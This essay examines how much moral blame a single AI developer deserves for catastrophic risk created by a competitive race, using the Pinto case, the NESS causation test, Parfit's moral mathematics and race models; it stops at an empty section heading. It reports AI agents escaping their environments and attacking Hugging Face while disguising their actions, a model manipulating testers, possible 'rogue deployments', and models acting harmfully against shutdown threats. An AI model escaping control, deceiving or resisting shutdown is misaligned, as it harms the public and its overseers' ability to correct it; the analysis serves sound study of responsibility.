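# How Much Blame One AI Developer Bears for Catastrophic Risk Created by a Race

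## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, build artificial intelligence close to the limit of what anyone can now build. These *developers* are in a *race*, meaning that they and the states behind them build more capable systems faster than they otherwise would because their rivals are doing so. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that address large dangers from their own models. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, compared these frameworks and found that they track misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as well as models that undermine human oversight or come to act on goals of their own. If the race makes a catastrophe of this kind more likely, how much blame does any one developer deserve? The question is hard because people usually blame a company for harm they can trace to it.

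### A harm that belongs to one firm

On May 28, 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and a Ford Galaxie rear-ended it. The collision punctured the Pinto's fuel tank, and flames filled the car. Lilly Gray, the driver, died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

Ford had crash-tested the design, and the tanks had leaked after impacts at 21 miles per hour. Cheap remedies existed. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe when a car of the Galaxie's size hit it at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The Galaxie had braked to somewhere between 28 and 37. The test results had gone up the chain to the officials who approved production, and a former head of the crash-testing program testified that management went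 ahead in order to save the money. (The court took the evidence in the light most favorable to the side that had won at trial, as appeal courts do.)

The Pinto was less deadly than its reputation suggests. WardsAuto, relaying a Ford manager's account of a 1991 law review article by Gary Schwartz, reported that rear-end explosions killed 27 people, not the thousands of popular belief, and that the car's overall deaths in 1975–76 were about level with the Toyota Corolla's. Even so, Lilly Gray's death is easy to trace to Ford, because Ford alone made the decision, the car was its own product, and the people hurt were riding in it.

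In a different case, five developers in two or more countries each release a new model every few months, and each cuts its safety testing short because the other four are doing the same. Some years later, a terrorist group uses one of the models to make a pathogen. Nobody could have predicted whose model it would be. Investigators may well identify the model after the attack, but all five companies contributed to the haste that let its flaw through, and four of them can truthfully say that their product hurt nobody. If one of the five had stopped early on, the risk might hardly have fallen. Most of the people killed never used any of the five products, so nobody can match the victims to one company's customers.

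### Many hands and surplus causes

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many agents contributed. He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute to a policy in many ways. The usual solutions were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole group, and he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official individually by two criteria, one causal and one volitional.

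Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives two criteria for holding a person responsible for an outcome. The causal criterion requires that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and the volitional criterion requires that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal criterion determines only whether someone can be responsible, while the volitional criterion can also determine how responsible they are, so two contributors to the same disaster can deserve very different amounts of blame.

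Thompson also recommended describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to name several people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) includes the example of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Four years later, investigations and lawsuits had not entirely settled which of several companies and individuals were responsible. Thompson argued that assigning individual blame also has a limit, because even after a fair judge has blamed everyone as far as possible, the size of such a disaster exceeds the sum of what the individuals did.

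Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument. Responsibility is spread across four levels: the company, where no single person is responsible for all the development decisions; the teams and outside suppliers who write the parts; the other programs on which the software depends; and the hardware. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes, and notes that any one person's failing might not have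 been fatal without the others. For today's models, Singhal adds the people who produced the training data, those who ranked the model's outputs and those who wrote its guiding principles.

All these contributors work on a single product, though. In a race, the contributors are whole companies competing with one another, each with its own finished product. Thompson wanted organizations to appoint overseers who would answer for the organization's structure the next time something went wrong. That remedy is harder to apply to a race because rival developers have no common organization that could appoint overseers.

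The problem of many hands is partly the difficulty of finding out who did what, but another difficulty remains even when everyone knows. Two campers each empty a bucket of water over a campfire at the same moment, and either bucket alone would have put it out. The result is *overdetermined*, meaning that it has more causes than it needs, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. Lawyers and philosophers often use a *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. On that test, neither camper put out the fire, which is absurd because their water put it out. If a catastrophe would happen with or without any given developer, every developer in the race could use the same test to argue that it was not a cause.

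### Causing, being to blame and being liable

The word "responsible" runs together three things, and the Pinto trial contained all of them.

A carburetor float had soaked up so much gasoline that it sank and stalled Lilly Gray's engine, and the driver of the Galaxie could not avoid the stalled car. Both the float and the driver helped cause her death, but a float cannot be blamed, and the court's account gives no reason to blame the driver. *Culpability*, the amount of moral blame an agent deserves, also depends on what the agent knew and could have done instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophical accounts require a causal connection, knowledge of the possible consequences and freedom to act. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* also distinguishes causation from blame, because even a good measure of how far someone's action caused an outcome leaves out intentions,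 foresight and whether the person had a justification.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or to prevent it, and it can exist without moral blame. The claim by Gray's family went to the jury on strict liability alone, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product without anyone proving it careless. Grimshaw's lawyers also argued negligence and sought punitive damages. They had to show malice to win those damages, so that part of the case came closer to a verdict on Ford's culpability. The jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial court cut to $3.5 million. An AI developer might likewise owe money without deserving much blame, or it might deserve a good deal of blame even if no court could make it pay.

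The question is how culpable an AI developer is for imposing a risk of catastrophe. A driver who goes down a school street at twice the speed limit deserves blame whether or not a child steps out. If the testimony against Ford was true, its officials were already to blame when the first Pintos left the factory, because they had exposed every owner to the danger, including the great majority whose cars never caught fire. We can therefore judge a developer now, before any catastrophe and without knowing whose model would cause it. Such a judgement requires some estimate of the risk and of the firm's part in it, and no test measures these the way a crash test measures a car's safety. It can leave open whether a catastrophe would add to the blame, which is an old dispute about moral luck.

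All this assumes that a company, and not only the people in it, can deserve blame. The assumption is reasonable for AI developers, though some philosophers dispute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes critics' worry that blaming a group may be unjust to members who did not cause the harm, and Thompson finds it unclear what it would mean for an organization to be a moral agent just like a person. But Ford had a procedure for getting test results to the people with the power to act on them, and for those people to commit the whole company to a design. AI developers have such procedures too, and their published frameworks describe some of them. Blaming the company on this basis doesn't excuse its executives.

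### The race in December 2026

The legal scholar Noam Kolt wrote in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that OpenAI and its competitors were in "a fierce race to win market share". At the start of 2025, Anthropic and Google were already building rival products. Nearly two years later, the strongest publicly available models come from those same three American companies. The best models whose weights anyone can download (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with the hardware can use to run the model) are Chinese, and they trail the best publicly available American models by months rather than years. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders cannot rank the companies with much confidence. The governments of the United States and China also have a stake in who wins, and perhaps a share of the blame.

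### Three candidate answers

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers together create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the chance would be 9.5 percent without one of them, firm A.

One answer is that A's blame shrinks as the number of developers in the race grows. A would be to blame for a fifth of the risk, or 2 percentage points, if there are five developers, and for a fiftieth if there are fifty. The best argument for this view is that there is only one catastrophe, so blaming each of five developers for all of it would count it five times.

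Alternatively, A may bear full blame for all 10 points, and so may each of the others. On this view, the blame A deserves depends on what A did, knew and could have done, none of which changes because four other firms did the same. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two independent assassins who both shoot a mayor when either bullet would have killed her. Each is fully responsible for the death. The article adds that people still tend to blame one culprit less once they have identified another. This is some reason to distrust the intuition that A's blame shrinks when others are also to blame, but it doesn't refute that intuition. A developer that adds a little to a shared risk also may not be much like an assassin whose bullet was enough to kill by itself.

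The remaining answer is that a developer is to blame for its *marginal contribution*, which is the total risk if it takes part minus the total risk if it doesn't. For A, that is half a percentage point. The argument for this answer is that A controls only the difference its own choices make, so it would be unfair to blame A for danger the world would have faced whatever A did.

How much blame A bears depends on what it knew and what alternatives it had, as well as on the percentage points of risk attributed to it. But the largest of these figures is twenty times the smallest, so a judge can't say even roughly how badly A has behaved without choosing among the answers.

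To choose among them, we first need to know how separate companies together produce one risk, and whether a firm that makes no difference to the total still contributes to it. We then need to know the size of the contribution, which depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which we compare the firm's effect. The next step is to assess the *replacement defence*, the claim that a developer is blameless, or less to blame, because someone else would have done the same. These questions should be settled before we ask whether blame can be divided at all, and before we look at how courts have handled harms that several firms produced together and that, unlike the Pinto's, cannot be separated. Finally, we consider what each developer knew, chose and did about the race, because two firms that add the same risk may deserve very different judgements.

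## How several developers together produce one risk

People who say that the race causes the risk can mean several things. Each developer may create a separate danger, so that more developers mean more danger. All the developers may create the same danger, which any one of them would create alone. Or most of the danger may come from competition between them, and would shrink if one of them left. A single developer's share of the total risk differs so much between these situations that anyone estimating it has to say first which one applies.

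Let v(S) be the chance of catastrophe if only the developers in the set S go ahead. This chance accounts for how those developers respond to one another. With developers A, B and C, the total risk is v(A, B, C), and C's marginal contribution is v(A, B, C) − v(A, B). The four examples below use invented numbers, and in all of them the risk is zero if nobody builds.

### Four examples

Developers are *independent sources* of risk when a failure at one does not change the chance of a failure at another. Suppose three such developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three avoid it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the total risk is 27.1 percent. With only two developers it would be 19 percent, so each developer adds 8.1 percentage points to the risk from the other two. That is a little less than the 10 points it would add if it were alone, because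 sometimes one of the others would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

Now suppose instead that all developers use the same training method, which has a 30 percent chance of having a fatal flaw. If it does, one developer is enough to cause the catastrophe. The risk is therefore 30 percent whether there is one developer or ten. Removing any one of the ten would not change the risk, so each adds nothing to it. This *shared flaw* case resembles the campfire that two campers put out with a bucket each, except that the catastrophe is not certain to happen.

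In a case of pure *rivalry*, either of two developers would work carefully if it were alone, and the risk would be 5 percent. Together they rush, and the risk is 30 percent. Each adds 25 percentage points, because if it withdrew, the other would work carefully. These additions sum to 50 points, which is more than the total risk of 30 percent. If the two were independent sources of risk at 5 percent each, the total would be 9.75 percent. The remaining 20 points or so exist only because each developer's presence makes the other rush.

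The last example has a *safer entrant*. An established developer working alone creates a 30 percent risk, and a more careful newcomer working alone would create a 5 percent risk. With both at work the risk is 27 percent, so the newcomer's marginal contribution is −3 percentage points. The total can fall only if the newcomer makes its rival safer, perhaps by publishing a safety technique that the rival adopts. If the rival carried on as before, the newcomer's own 5 percent would raise the total to 33.5 percent. If the newcomer's risk stays at 5 percent, the rival's has to fall from 30 to about 23 percent. The newcomer's model could still cause the catastrophe, even though its entry lowers the total risk.

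Marginal contributions therefore need not add up to the total risk. With independent sources, they add up to 24.3 points out of a total of 27.1. With a shared flaw, they add up to zero when the total is 30, and with rivalry, they add up to 50 when the total is 30. If we blamed each developer for exactly its marginal contribution, we would leave some of the risk unassigned in the first case, leave all of it unassigned in the second, and assign more than exists in the third. The Shapley value is one way to make the shares add up to the total, but nobody has shown that shares of blame have to do so.

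### How far the developers' failures are shared

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with some autonomy) broke out of their closed environments and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used library of open-source code. Defense One (2026) reported that they disguised their actions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it would be a mistake to treat this as one company's failure. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) examined three incidents from that summer, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic models. In one, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during security tests that a British government institute had permitted. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) raises the question of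 whether the leading companies have crossed a capability threshold together.

Earlier, in February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a broader pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and described the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge.

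Several companies therefore have the same kind of problem, but this doesn't establish a shared flaw like the one in the example, because independent sources can fail in similar ways. Three factories that store the same chemical may each have a fire, but closing one would still make the town safer. One developer's presence would make no difference only if its models failed in the same circumstances as its rivals' models, not just in the same way.

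*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that a developer explain why bad behavior in a rival's model would not also appear in its own. There are theoretical reasons to expect some overlap. The usual explanations for such behavior include reward misspecification, in which training rewards something other than what the developer intended, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Neither is specific to one company's training methods.

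*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, the strongest models could have the most errors in common.

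Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models with downloadable weights on true-or-false claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity and correlated the errors of each pair, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With one method of reading the verdicts, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With another, it was 0.42 and 0.35. Choosing a model from a different developer therefore made errors only a little more independent.

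A correlation of 0.26 is nevertheless a long way from a fully shared flaw. Suppose two developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the total risk is 19 percent, and each developer adds 9 points to the risk from the other alone. If their failures always coincide, the total is 10 percent and each adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.26, the total is 16.7 percent and each adds 6.7 points, which is closer to independence. The 0.26 figure comes from true-or-false questions and was not meant for this purpose, and catastrophic failures might be much more or much less closely related than factual errors.

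Tests of harmful behavior are also evidence against a single flaw that all companies' models share to the same degree. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put ten models from five companies through 35 simulated office jobs, 25 times each. While working through its email, the model came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and a chance to respond harmfully. Models from almost every company sometimes did so, but the rates differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Two of Google's Gemini models did worst, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved.

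The spread of models from one company to the next can produce something like a shared flaw even when the developers' methods differ. Downloadable models trail the leading ones by only months, so any help that a leading developer's model could give someone building a weapon might soon be available from a downloadable model too. The leader might therefore account for much of the risk over the next three months but hardly any over ten years, so v(S) needs a time limit to be usable. A short gap doesn't prove that the followers copied the leader, however, since they may have found the same techniques independently.

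### What rivalry adds

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the frontier of automated AI development. It warns of a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

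The signatories know better than almost anyone how their companies decide when to train and release a model, and some of them make those decisions. Their statement is good evidence that they feel the pressure. It is weaker evidence of how much danger the pressure creates, and it gives no estimate. The signatories also have an interest in the matter, because a company looks less blameworthy if it had no choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that critics of such proposals have warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

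According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and a country that requires safety measures may fall behind one that doesn't. Several developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. These pressures suggest that racing raises the risk, though *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues at length that racing is unwise, presents this as an assumption and cites earlier arguments for it.

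One of those earlier works, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), presents a mathematical model of an AI race that later modelers still start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some number μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, and the losers' choices have no further effect. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

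Suppose n teams are racing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But the team wins one time in n, and the cut makes disaster more likely by ε when it does, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

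With μ and e both equal to 1, this gives a risk of 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety and create no risk, so each of two teams adds 50 percentage points, and their additions sum to 100, twice the total risk. Four teams would create a 75 percent risk, so each of five teams adds only 5 points, and their additions sum to 25, well below the total of 80. Under the same competitive pressure, a team's marginal contribution can therefore look much larger in a race of two than in a race of five.

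Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk falls when capability matters more than haste and when the teams are less hostile. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams have more information. With two teams in the same example, it is 67 percent instead of 50 if each team knows the other's capability. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except in some races where each team knows only its own capability.

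Two of the model's assumptions fit the present race poorly. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but several companies now have powerful AI systems at the same time. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out, the model leaves out how they might watch and respond to each other.

The Vanderbilt University economist Mattias Polborn dropped the assumption that only the winner matters. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every developer has a product and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product more competitive. Beyond some unknown threshold, the technology causes a catastrophe for everybody, and only the least restricted product determines whether anyone crosses it. A developer that is stricter than its rivals therefore loosens its restrictions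 to match theirs, since this makes its product more competitive without adding to the danger. All the developers end up with equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

Polborn's model has a strange consequence for the number of firms. He gives a worked example in which winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. If the strongest product also has a large advantage, his formula gives a risk of 42 percent with two developers, 35 percent with four and 32 percent with five. A fifth developer that is exactly as reckless as the other four *lowers* the risk by about 3 points. The reason is that a small loosening is less likely to win the prize when there are more rivals to beat. (These figures are for the safest outcome that competition allows. Complete recklessness by everyone is always another possible outcome.)

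A year later, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reached the opposite result with a different model, in which firms divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same pool, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the danger rises. So economists can't yet say whether one more competitor makes a race safer or more dangerous without first choosing between models. Polborn's earlier result is still a warning that a firm can have a negative marginal contribution without being any more careful than its rivals.

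Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons companies rush. First, a catastrophe would destroy every company's business, but each company counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. Second, a company can take the market from its rivals by arriving early. In Gan's main scenario, one of three racing companies accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger 33 times as much as the three would require under a common rule. Competition for the market accounts for about nine-tenths of the reduction the racing company requires.

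The resulting risk is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan set up the calculation so that an additional company working at the same speed as the others adds no danger of its own. The whole increase therefore comes from rivalry. A common rule for all three companies would reduce the risk from 75 percent to 6 percent. If one company slowed almost to a stop and the other two responded in their own interest, the risk would fall only to 57 percent.

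The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed speed of racing. Starting from 25 percent, a common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Rivalry also doesn't have to end in a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that two firms that care only about profit may both hold back when the danger is high enough. Whether real rivals would do so matters for the replacement defence.

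### Whether a careful company makes its rivals safer

Anthropic has presented itself as something like the safer entrant. Amodei describes its aim as a "race to the top", in which the company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and gets AI companies to compete on safety. This claim also concerns Anthropic's rivals. If they don't become safer, even a careful newcomer adds its own risk to theirs.

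UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed. A cautious project with government support could have the same effect. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, one developer's care achieves nothing unless the least careful developer also changes.

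The *AM-Bench* results support half of Anthropic's claim. One of its models behaved much better than the others, but two of Google's had the highest rates of misbehavior, so whatever Anthropic had done right had not spread to every rival. A single test can't settle the matter, because Google's models might have been even worse without Anthropic's example. By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that investing in safety was enough and had concluded that the companies must also slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities.

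### Structures that hold at once

The four structures can coexist because "catastrophe" covers several dangers. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so one careless developer may be enough to create this danger. Agents that escape control inside a company are closer to independent sources of risk, since each company runs its own agents on its own systems, although shared training methods make the failures somewhat correlated. Competition can rush developers in both cases.

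Two structures can also combine within a single danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leader's technology determines the chance of disaster, however close the runner-up is. The runner-up therefore adds no risk directly, but its presence gives the leader a reason to go further than it would have gone alone, so it may still raise the risk a good deal.

We can only guess at v(S) for the set of developers that exists, and we have never observed any other set. We don't know how closely catastrophic failures at different companies would coincide, how much more careful the remaining developers would be if one left, or how widely one company's safety methods spread to the others.

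These gaps would remain even if everyone agreed that two similar developers together create a 35 percent risk. If all of that risk comes from a shared flaw, each developer adds nothing to the risk the other would create alone. If the developers are independent sources of risk, each would create about 19.4 percent alone and adds 15.6 points to the other's. The risk could also be a mixture, with a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw and a separate danger at each company that rivalry raises from 5 percent to 15 percent. Each developer would then create a 14.5 percent risk alone and add 20.5 points to the other's. None of those 20.5 points comes from the shared flaw, although each company would run the full 10 percent chance of it by going ahead.

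## Whether a developer that makes no difference still contributes

If either company in that mixture had stopped alone, the public would have been no safer from the shared flaw. Does it follow that neither company contributes to that part of the risk? If so, we needn't ask how much blame either deserves for it.

### How the but-for test clears every developer

Suppose that only developers A, B and C release models with a certain fatal flaw, that any one of these models is enough for a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe happens. If A had not released its model, the catastrophe would still have happened because B's and C's models would have been in use. A was therefore not a cause on the but-for test, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. The test implies that none of the three developers caused the catastrophe, even though it would not have happened if they had all held back.

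If A had been the only developer, it would have been a cause under the but-for test. Once B makes the same mistake, A no longer counts as one. Strangely, then, two reckless companies can each avoid counting as a cause because the other was reckless too.

Lawyers face this problem when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, review several attempts to rescue the but-for test. Some lawyers describe the harm in more detail, as the destruction of the house *by two fires*, so that each fire becomes necessary for the harm. But this method can make anything a cause. For example, if we describe an injury as an injury to a man wearing a hat, the hat becomes one of its causes.

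Others apply the test to both fires together, since the house would still be standing if neither fire had occurred. But a real cause paired with an irrelevant fact would pass the same test. The philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted that the two fires together were a cause but denied that either was a cause individually. Friedrich Toepel, who defends the but-for test, also holds that neither fire was individually a cause. According to Wright and Puppe, almost no other lawyers agree with him, and although a few courts have insisted on the but-for test, most find some way to treat both fires as causes.

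### The NESS test

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker kind of necessity in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, revived and corrected this idea and called it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". On the NESS test, something is a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, even if another set would also have been sufficient.

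To apply the test to A, we list conditions that are together enough for the catastrophe, leaving out B and C: A's release of its model, the flaw, the circumstances that trigger it, and the lack of any defense. Without A's release, the remaining conditions are not enough, so A is a cause. We can make similar lists for B and for C. Leaving B and C off A's list doesn't require us to imagine a world without them, only to check that they did nothing to stop A's model from doing its damage. The victim's hat fails the test because any list that is enough with the hat is also enough without it.

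The test also works when nobody's contribution is enough alone. If three people vote for a harmful measure that needs two votes, each vote is a necessary part of a pair that is enough to pass it, so all three voters are causes.

Wright and Puppe disagree about contributions of unequal size. Suppose a catastrophe takes two million AI agents that have escaped control, and a large developer has lost control of two million while a small one has lost control of one million. On Wright's view the small developer is also a cause, because its million agents and at least a million of the large developer's make up a sufficient set. Puppe would count only the large developer, whose agents were enough on their own. Wright's view seems to fit the physical facts better, since it can hardly matter to the victims which company supplied which agents. He adds that the law generally excuses a contributor whose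 part was trivial by comparison, but for reasons unrelated to causation.

Whether a developer is a cause also depends on timing. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, only the first is a cause. Likewise, if A's model causes the catastrophe on Monday and B's would have caused it on Friday, B did not cause it.

In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) questioned what "sufficient" means in Wright's analysis, though they reported that most scholars thought it an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. A lethal dose of poison with no antidote is sufficient for death under the laws of nature, but if someone beheads the victim an hour later, the poison isn't what kills them. Wright and Puppe answer that a set of conditions is sufficient in the relevant sense only if the whole causal process actually ran its course, which the poisoning did not. Some critics find this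 circular, because we seem to need the idea of a cause to recognize such a process. The objection matters more for defining causation than for deciding cases, since a judge can usually tell which process killed the victim.

### Applying the test to a risk

The larger difficulty in judging developers is that the NESS test requires an actual outcome and a complete set of actual conditions, and the catastrophe hasn't happened. In *Loss of chance*, a message to other lawyers, Wright (2007) wrote that probabilities calculated beforehand only give "betting odds" on what happened or was likely to happen. They can't show that one thing caused another.

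We might ask instead how likely each developer is to *become* a cause. Suppose three developers share a training method that has a 30 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If the flaw would make all three models fail together, all three developers would cause the catastrophe, so each has a 30 percent chance of becoming a cause. If the first model to fail would do all the damage, only one developer would cause it, so each has a 10 percent chance, assuming each is equally likely to be first. The chances differ only because of the timing of the failures, which has nothing to do with how the companies behaved.

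It is better to treat people's exposure to the danger as the outcome, because exposure, unlike the catastrophe, has already happened. A's use of the method, the 30 percent chance that the method is flawed, and the lack of a defense are together enough to expose the public to a 30 percent risk. Without A's use, the other two conditions are not enough. A's use is therefore a necessary element of a set sufficient for the exposure. The same is true of B's and C's use, even though the exposure would be just as great if any one of the three had not used the method.

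This goes further than Wright does. We already blame a driver who speeds past a school for exposing the children to danger, so we treat risk as something a person can cause, though someone might object that it is only a measure of our ignorance. If one driver can expose the children to danger, it would be odd if two could not, merely because either one's speeding would have been enough.

### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

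Parfit (1984) approached the same problem from ethics in *Reasons and Persons*. In a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", he first rejected the idea that each person's effect is an equal share of what the group does. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and four others are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. On the equal-share view, joining counts as saving twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would save the miners without you, so joining them saves no one and leaves the ten to die.

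In a second case, the rescue of a hundred miners needs you as its fourth member, but you could save fifty people elsewhere instead. Your share of the rescue would be only twenty-five lives, yet if you leave, all hundred miners die. Parfit concluded that we should measure an act's effect by comparing what happens if we do it with what happens if we don't. That gives the right answer to both rescues and is close to the idea of marginal contribution.

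Parfit's measure gives the wrong answer when two gunmen, X and Y, shoot a man who would have died from either bullet, like the mayor shot by two assassins. Neither gunman makes him worse off, given what the other does, so by this measure neither harms him. To avoid the absurd conclusion that neither acts wrongly, Parfit added the principle that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

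Parfit picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The group must be the smallest because adding a passing stranger to X and Y gives another group that could have prevented the death, and the stranger did nothing wrong. In the shooting, the smallest group is X and Y. For the three developers with the flawed method, it is all three, because the danger would have remained unless all three had acted differently. The rule gives no single answer for the harmful measure that needed two votes and got three. Any two of the voters could have defeated it, so there are three smallest groups. We could say that belonging to one of these groups is enough, in which case all three voters contribute, as they do on the NESS test.

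Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, defended a reading of Parfit on which an act belongs to the set of acts that together cause a harm because of its own causal relation to that harm, even if it makes no difference to the outcome. Merely taking part in something doesn't make an act wrong. This seems the right reading for AI companies. A developer shares in the blame for a flawed method only if it uses the method or does something else that helps to produce the danger. Being in the same industry as those who use the method isn't enough.

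### Wrong together but not separately

Parfit later changed his mind. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does together. He now thought that X and Y together acted wrongly although neither did so individually, at least in an "objective" sense of wrongness that depends on all the facts and implies no blame. He credited the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Group Morality* (1987) with persuading him that a group can have an alternative that no member has alone.

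An AI race can have this structure. Suppose that two developers create a 30 percent risk if both rush and a 5 percent risk if both slow down. If only one slows down, the risk is 32 percent, because the more reckless company takes the lead. When both are rushing, either one would make things worse by slowing down alone. Each does the best it can given what the other is doing, but together they create a risk six times as high as necessary. The objection to Parfit's earlier principle is that the two acting wrongly together doesn't automatically mean that either acts wrongly individually.

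Parfit thought a group cannot deserve blame that none of its members deserves, because blame attaches only to individuals. *Non-distributive blameworthiness* (2009) adapts one of Jackson's examples to argue that several people's actions can be blameworthy together even when none is blameworthy separately. On either view, blaming a single developer requires more than the premise that the industry as a whole has acted wrongly.

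In his draft, Parfit did not excuse the two gunmen. If neither knew about the other, Parfit thought each was guilty because each had tried to commit murder, and this judgment needs no theory of causation. If they had agreed beforehand to shoot, each made a difference at that point by making the other more likely to shoot. The case is harder if they made no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot. Even then, Parfit thought, a person should hold back if they lose nothing by it and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too, because doing so can't make matters worse and might make them better. If there is no such chance, the answer depends on the person's motives.

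The last case is rarer among AI developers than it may seem. They watch one another and respond, so a company that joins a race may well have made its rivals hurry, just as an agreement between the gunmen would have made each more likely to shoot. Companies also can't be certain what their rivals will do next year. But a company usually gives something up by holding back, and if holding back also raises the risk, as in the example with 32 percent, Parfit's argument for holding back anyway no longer works. Jackson's point is strongest there and much weaker for a shared flaw, where a company that stops using the method leaves the public no worse off.

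### Helping without making a difference

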